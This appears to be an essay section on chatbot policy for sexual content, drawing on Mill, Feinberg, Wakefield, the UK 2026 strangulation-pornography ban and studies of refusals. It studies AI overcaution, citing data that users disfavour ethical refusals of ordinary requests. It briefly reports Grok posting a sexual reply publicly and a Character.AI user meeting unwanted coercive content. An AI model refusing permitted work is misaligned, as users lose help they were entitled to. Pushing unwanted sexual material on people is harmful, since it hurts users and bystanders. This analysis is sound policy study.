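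*Liberty-Limiting Principles, Justifications for Law*, a set of teaching notes on Feinberg, lists four possible grounds for restricting freedom: harm to others, paternalism (protecting people from themselves), moralism (preventing conduct because it is immoral) and offence. The questions about minors, real people and unwilling people mostly concern harm to others. The question about physical danger is paternalistic, at least when only the user is at risk.

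Mill allowed something close to the harm-based rule. He wrote that a passer-by may pull a man back from an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, because the man does not want to fall into the river. Once the man knows the danger, the choice is his. The harm-based rule goes further, because it withholds the breathing technique even from a man who has read the warning. A developer can answer that declining to teach someone is not the same as stopping him. By the same reasoning, Mill's principle doesn't oblige any company to write erotica, because it limits what society may forbid. A developer can still use the principle to tell good reasons for refusing from bad ones.

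### Wakefield's account of disorder

Psychiatrists also use the idea of harm, but they usually mean harm to the patient. The best-known theory is Jerome Wakefield's, which he has argued for since the early 1990s and which defines a mental disorder as a "harmful dysfunction". According to *Defining mental disorder*, the condition must harm the person who has it, or deprive them of some benefit, by the standards of their own culture. It must also result from a dysfunction, which *How Many People have Alcohol Use Disorders?* explains as a psychological mechanism's failure to do what natural selection shaped it to do. Losing a job or a marriage is a harm but not a dysfunction in this sense.

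*Should Behavior Harmful to Others Be a Sufficient Criterion of Mental Disorders?* explains why Wakefield requires both dysfunction and harm. A definition based only on dysfunction would count people as disordered even if they were neither suffering nor impaired, while one based only on values could classify any behaviour that society dislikes as a disorder. Under this theory, a contented foot fetishist has no disorder, whatever caused his interest, because it does him no harm. A man who pressures reluctant dates until they give in harms other people, but he has no disorder either if his mind is working as it evolved to.

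Wakefield's theory helps explain why Criterion B works so badly as a rule for refusals. The criterion's clause about distress and impairment uses Wakefield's idea of harm, and its clause about nonconsenting people uses Mill's. Normally, only harm in Mill's sense, harm to others, is a reason to refuse a request.

The idea of dysfunction would not help a developer much. Someone could argue that sexual desire evolved for reproduction, so a foot fetish must be a malfunction. The same argument would make homosexuality a malfunction, and then only a culture's view of what counts as harm would keep it from being a disorder. *What are Mental Disorders?* notes that judgments about how much suffering is excessive vary between periods and cultures. A company with users in a hundred countries can't base its refusals on judgments that vary this way.

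### Disputed harm and harm spread thin

People who want to ban something tend to argue that it causes harm, even when harm is unlikely, because the harm principle is the one nearly everybody accepts. The teaching notes on Feinberg make this point about laws, and it applies equally to content policies. A grader who finds a fetish repellent can write that it "degrades" people, and the request is then refused for being atypical, though the stated reason is harm.

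*Normative preconditions for the assessment of mental disorder* explains why such disputes are hard to settle. Drawing on the philosopher and psychiatrist Bill Fulford, it argues that calling a broken leg bad is also a value judgment, but one so widely shared that nobody notices it. People's values differ much more about sexuality. The harm-based rule reduces this problem because a grader has to name the person who would be hurt, such as the woman in the picture, the neighbour, or the user with a rope round his neck. The exception is a story about an invented child, where the rule relies on a risk to children in general.

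A serious objection to this approach is that it ignores harm spread thinly over many people. Suppose that stories about coercion led one reader in 100,000 to commit an assault he would not otherwise have committed. Among ten million readers that would be 100 assaults, and no study of ordinary size would detect the effect. But an equally small effect in the other direction would prevent 100 assaults, and the research on violent pornography is too weak to show which effect is more likely for stories. Someone who thinks harm is clearly more likely could reasonably want a stricter rule.

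### Offence

Feinberg thought that preventing serious offence to other people, like preventing harm, could justify a prohibition. This offence principle explains why a couple may not have sex on a crowded bus, even though the other passengers would not be injured.

He judged how serious an offence was by how strong and lasting it was, whether people could easily avoid it, and whether they had accepted the risk of it. These tests give little reason to prohibit a private story, because its only reader asked for it. Other people may be offended to know that such stories exist, but nobody makes them read one. Offence matters more when a chatbot posts its reply in public, as Grok did, or introduces a sexual scene that the user didn't want. The question about the user and the setting covers most of these cases.

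### Britain's ban on pictures of strangulation

A rule based on harm can still forbid things that many consenting adults enjoy. Since 6 November 2026, it has been a crime in England and Wales to possess or publish pornographic images that explicitly and realistically show strangulation or suffocation. The maximum sentences are two years for possession and five for publication, according to the Ministry of Justice's guidance, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). The people shown need only look real, so the law includes acted and AI-generated scenes, as a government explanation in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) confirms. It does not cover written stories.

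The UK government is banning pornography that depicts strangulation because it says such material risks "normalising" harmful conduct, not because the interest is rare. *UK government to ban porn depicting strangulation and incest from November* (Wells, 2026) reports that the ban followed a review by Baroness Bertin, a Conservative peer, which found depictions of choking "rife" on popular sites. The review also described a 14-year-old pupil who wanted his teacher to explain how to choke a girl during sex. The government has a stronger case for this ban than it would for banning pictures of shoes, because choking can injure or kill a willing partner.

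That story is a good argument for keeping the material away from children, but a weaker one for imprisoning an adult who owns an acted scene in which nobody was choked. The government accepted in the Lords that much of the material would not show an unlawful act. Its case therefore depends on viewers copying what they see, the kind of diffuse harm that researchers have struggled to measure. The justice minister Alex Davies-Jones said that the law was not about "criminalising harmless sexual preferences", but some people with this preference will see little difference between criminalising it and criminalising the material that depicts it.

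In the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the test of harm for England and Wales is mainly about consent, while the Scottish test is about what happened to someone's body. In England and Wales, a couple who film themselves have a defence if they took part directly, nobody suffered "non-consensual harm", and they share the film only with each other. The Scottish version, which takes effect on a date Scottish ministers choose, allows the defence only if no real strangulation or suffocation took place.

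The law has already affected more than choking. Wells (2026) reports in *UK porn site will revoke access to 17 fetish categories* that one site's withdrawn categories include face-sitting and hand-over-mouth scenes. Some of these fall within the ministry's description of suffocation, which mentions covering the mouth and nose, but a hand over the mouth alone may not stop anyone breathing. Because the penalties include prison, a business will block the doubtful cases too. The Free Speech Coalition's *FSC Publishes Guidance on New UK Pornography Laws* calls the law vague and objects that it targets "legal, consensual sexual activity between adults". The coalition has an interest because it represents the adult industry, but its description of much of the material matches what the government told the Lords. Sri Lasya M (2026) reports in *Is Banning Choking Porn Too Extreme?* that some young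 viewers also doubt that the ban was right.

Under the illustrative rule, a service for adults could write a story in which one invented adult willingly lets another choke her. It would not explain how to choke a partner, and it would tell anyone who asked that the practice can kill. The rule would also allow a realistic picture of invented adults doing this, but the law in England and Wales would require a developer to refuse. The Act defines publishing as making an image available to another person by any means, so a company that generated the picture for a customer might commit an offence as well as the customer. The Act also lets ministers extend Britain's online safety duties to AI services that generate illegal content. They must report on their progress by 31 December 2026 unless they have put draft regulations before Parliament.

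The same Act bans realistic pornographic images of adults pretending to be under 16, unless the idea that they are really that age is "fanciful". The ban presumably doesn't cover images of someone who is obviously middle-aged. For age-play pictures, British law and the harm-based rule have mostly the same result, but the rule also rules out written scenes, which the Act doesn't cover.

### What refusals cost

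Refusing too much annoys people. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, studied 49,938 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users type a request, see replies from two models and choose the better one. Pasch trained a classifier on 3,500 hand-labelled replies and used it to sort each reply by whether the model had refused and why. The classifier was about 88 percent accurate.

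| Type of reply | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Answer with an ethical caution | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Refusal for technical reasons | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Refusal for ethical reasons | 8% | 51% | 41% |

Users chose ethical refusals less than a quarter as often as ordinary answers. When choosing directly between the two, they picked the refusal only 4 percent of the time. They minded refusals less when the request was clearly sensitive, or when the refusal was detailed and responded to what they had asked.

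The figure for cautions is the most useful to a developer. Models that raised an ethical concern and then answered did as well as models that simply answered, which is encouraging for requests such as the one about rope, where the best reply is an answer with a warning. However, the comparison is not controlled, because the requests that models refused were probably more troubling than those they answered with a caution.

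The comparisons cover every kind of request, not just sexual ones. Pasch first published the study in January 2025, so the models are old. More importantly, only the people who made the requests voted. A man who wants help spying on his neighbour will prefer the model that helps him, and the neighbour's preference isn't counted. The study therefore gives a reason to avoid unnecessary refusals, but we can't use it to decide which refusals those are.

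Users who are refused can also go elsewhere. *User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) uses data from the same site to estimate how refusals affect people's choice of model. It finds that stricter moderation by companies with proprietary models lets lower-quality open models compete for users with risky requests. A company that refuses to write the foot-fetish story therefore loses a customer without preventing anything, since he will probably get a slightly worse story elsewhere. This argument is weaker for the picture of the colleague. He may still harm her with another tool, but the company will not have made the picture, and some people will give up.

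### Settings for sexual chat

A developer can also reduce harm without refusing. *OpenAI's NSFW policy*, a forum post by someone who welcomed OpenAI's interest in adult content, proposes several controls for users:

- a choice of explicitness before the conversation starts, from the level of a romance novel upwards
- limits on the days, hours, number of chats or number of turns
- a button for leaving quickly
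- red lines that the model must never cross

The author's reason is that, in their own experience, it is "easy to overstep your own boundaries and get hurt" with a model that has no limits. Nobody seems to have tested these settings together, but most are easy to add, and they deal with problems that a refusal can't. Red lines would help the Character.AI user who met a scene of sexual coercion, and a limit on hours would help the man with the boots. People don't always know in advance what will upset them, so one commenter suggests showing users sample stories at each level and seeing how they react. That might work better than a menu, though it would also show some people material they would rather not see.

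The post also argues against having the chatbot sometimes refuse consent on its own behalf. If it said it wasn't in the mood, users might keep reloading the app until it agreed, which is a bad habit to practise. They might also form false ideas about what the model is. Another commenter asks whether erotic e-books should refuse to open on certain days. The comparison is a bit unfair, because a book doesn't reply, but the commenter is right that a pretended refusal protects nobody.

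Each setting gives the model another rule to apply, and models still make many mistakes with rules that depend on one another. In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,000 conversations, each with written policies averaging about 20 rules, and asked them to list every rule that the conversation broke. The best model, GPT-5.5, got the whole list right in 54.0 percent of cases when the rules were independent. Its score fell to 35.3 percent when some rules created exceptions to others or added conditions, and to 12.9 percent when the researchers rewrote the policies in invented terms so that the model couldn't rely on what it already knew.

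Listing every broken rule is much harder than deciding whether to refuse, and five questions are easier to follow than 20 rules. Newer models may also do better. Still, the fall from 54.0 to 35.3 percent is a warning for any rule with exceptions, such as one that excludes erotica from a homework app but still allows advice in an emergency. Before relying on the five questions, a developer could run the missing experiment by testing a model on the requests about the invented couples and the named colleague, with and without the questions in its instructions.
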